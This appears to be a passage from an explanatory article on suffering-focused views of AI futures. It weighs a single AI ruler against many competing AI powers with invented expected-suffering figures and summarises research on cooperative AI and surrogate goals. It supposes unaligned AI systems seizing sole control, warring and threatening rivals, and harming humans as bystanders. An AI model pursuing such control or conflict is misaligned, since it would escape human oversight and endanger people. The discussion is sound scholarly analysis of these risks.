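The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an unaligned singleton would cause 100 units of suffering and an aligned one none. If a single ruler has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, expected suffering is 90 units. It is also 90 units with many powers if each causes suffering in proportion to its resources and the aligned systems control a tenth of those resources. Having many powers might therefore raise humanity's chance of survival from 10 to 60 per cent without changing expected suffering. If the aligned systems could bargain away a third of the suffering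 the others cause, the total would fall to 60 units. If threats and wars instead added 40 units, it would rise to 130.

An aligned system might also care about humans but neglect digital minds. The figure of zero would then be too optimistic in both kinds of world. Someone with a suffering-focused view therefore needs to know what the aligned systems value beyond human survival, and whether rivals would trade with or threaten them.

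Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world of many powers, but they accept that persistent conflict could reverse this conclusion. Humanity might become a civilian casualty of wars between AI systems, and a single gamble on one ruler could then be safer.

### Changing a singleton's values or its chances

Early efforts might change the values that a singleton would have, or the chance that one forms. The effects can be very different. Let q be the chance that a singleton forms, p the chance that it cares about suffering if it does, and M the suffering that a world of many powers would cause. If an indifferent singleton would cause 100 units and a caring one none, then

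expected suffering = q × (1 − p) × 100 + (1 − q) × M

The table starts with a 20 per cent chance of a singleton and a 40 per cent chance that it cares. The table then raises each chance by ten percentage points. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Expected suffering if M = 40 | Expected suffering if M = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 76 |
| Singleton more likely to care (50%) | 42 | 74 |
| Singleton more likely to form (30%) | 46 | 74 |
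| Both | 43 | 71 |

Making a singleton more likely to care reduces suffering in both columns. Making a singleton more likely to form increases suffering when M is 40, because a singleton with a 60 per cent chance of being indifferent would cause 60 units on average. It would reduce suffering only if many powers would cause more than 60 units. Someone who thought the two values of M equally likely would have no reason to promote or oppose a singleton, but would still expect to prevent two units of suffering by making it more likely to care.

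One project can have both effects. Suppose campaigners help the AI company that cares most about digital minds get ahead of its competitors. If this raises the chance of a singleton by ten percentage points but the chance that it cares about digital minds by only five, expected suffering with M at 40 rises to 44.5 units, so the campaigners would have made the future worse despite improving the singleton's values. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, makes the general point that measures against one risk may increase another.

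The formula also shows the value of making a world of many powers less harmful. Reducing M from 40 to 36 would prevent 3.2 units, more than raising p by ten points, because in this example a singleton has only a 20 per cent chance of forming. The comparison ignores how difficult each change would be and assumes that each would last. If AI systems made a peace agreement that broke down after a century, it would prevent far less.

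### What suffering-focused authors recommend

DiGiovanni considers cooperative AI, which is research on how to prevent destructive conflict between AI systems, one of the most robust approaches. For example, companies that train their systems separately might give them incompatible standards for a fair bargain, and two systems would then fail to agree even if both aimed for peace. He therefore also recommends more coordination between AI companies. He does not propose either promoting or preventing a singleton.

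One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, for example by training it to care about a worthless object as much as it cares about the minds it wants to protect. A rival could then threaten to destroy the object instead of hurting anyone, and if it carried out the threat, no one would suffer. This would work only if the rival believed the AI cared about the object. It could also backfire if rivals made more threats because carrying them out had become easier.

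DiGiovanni is less confident about alignment work and concludes that it is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks. It would reduce the danger from AI outside human control, but an aligned AI might obey a cruel owner or spread life without preventing its suffering. Partial success could also produce an AI with the almost-right values that Gloor warns about.

People similarly disagree about persuading others to care about more kinds of minds. Supporters expect this to protect animals and digital minds from neglect. Tomasik and Magnus Vinding, another suffering-focused writer, have warned that people who value such minds might also create more of them, some with miserable lives. Opposing campaigns can also cancel each other out, which is one argument for compromises like the one Tomasik recommends on space settlement.

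The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, has looked for political changes that would reduce polarisation and help a minority who care about less powerful beings to bargain with the majority. DiGiovanni thinks such reforms are particularly useful if lock-in is far away. Assadi, who is not writing from a suffering-focused position, suggests that promoting cooperation between countries may be better than promoting a world government, which could become a tyranny.

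Finally, DiGiovanni suggests preparing later generations, who will know more about s-risks but may have less time to act, to deal with them. This doesn't require predicting the distant future in detail, but it works only if the people who inherit the knowledge still want to use it.
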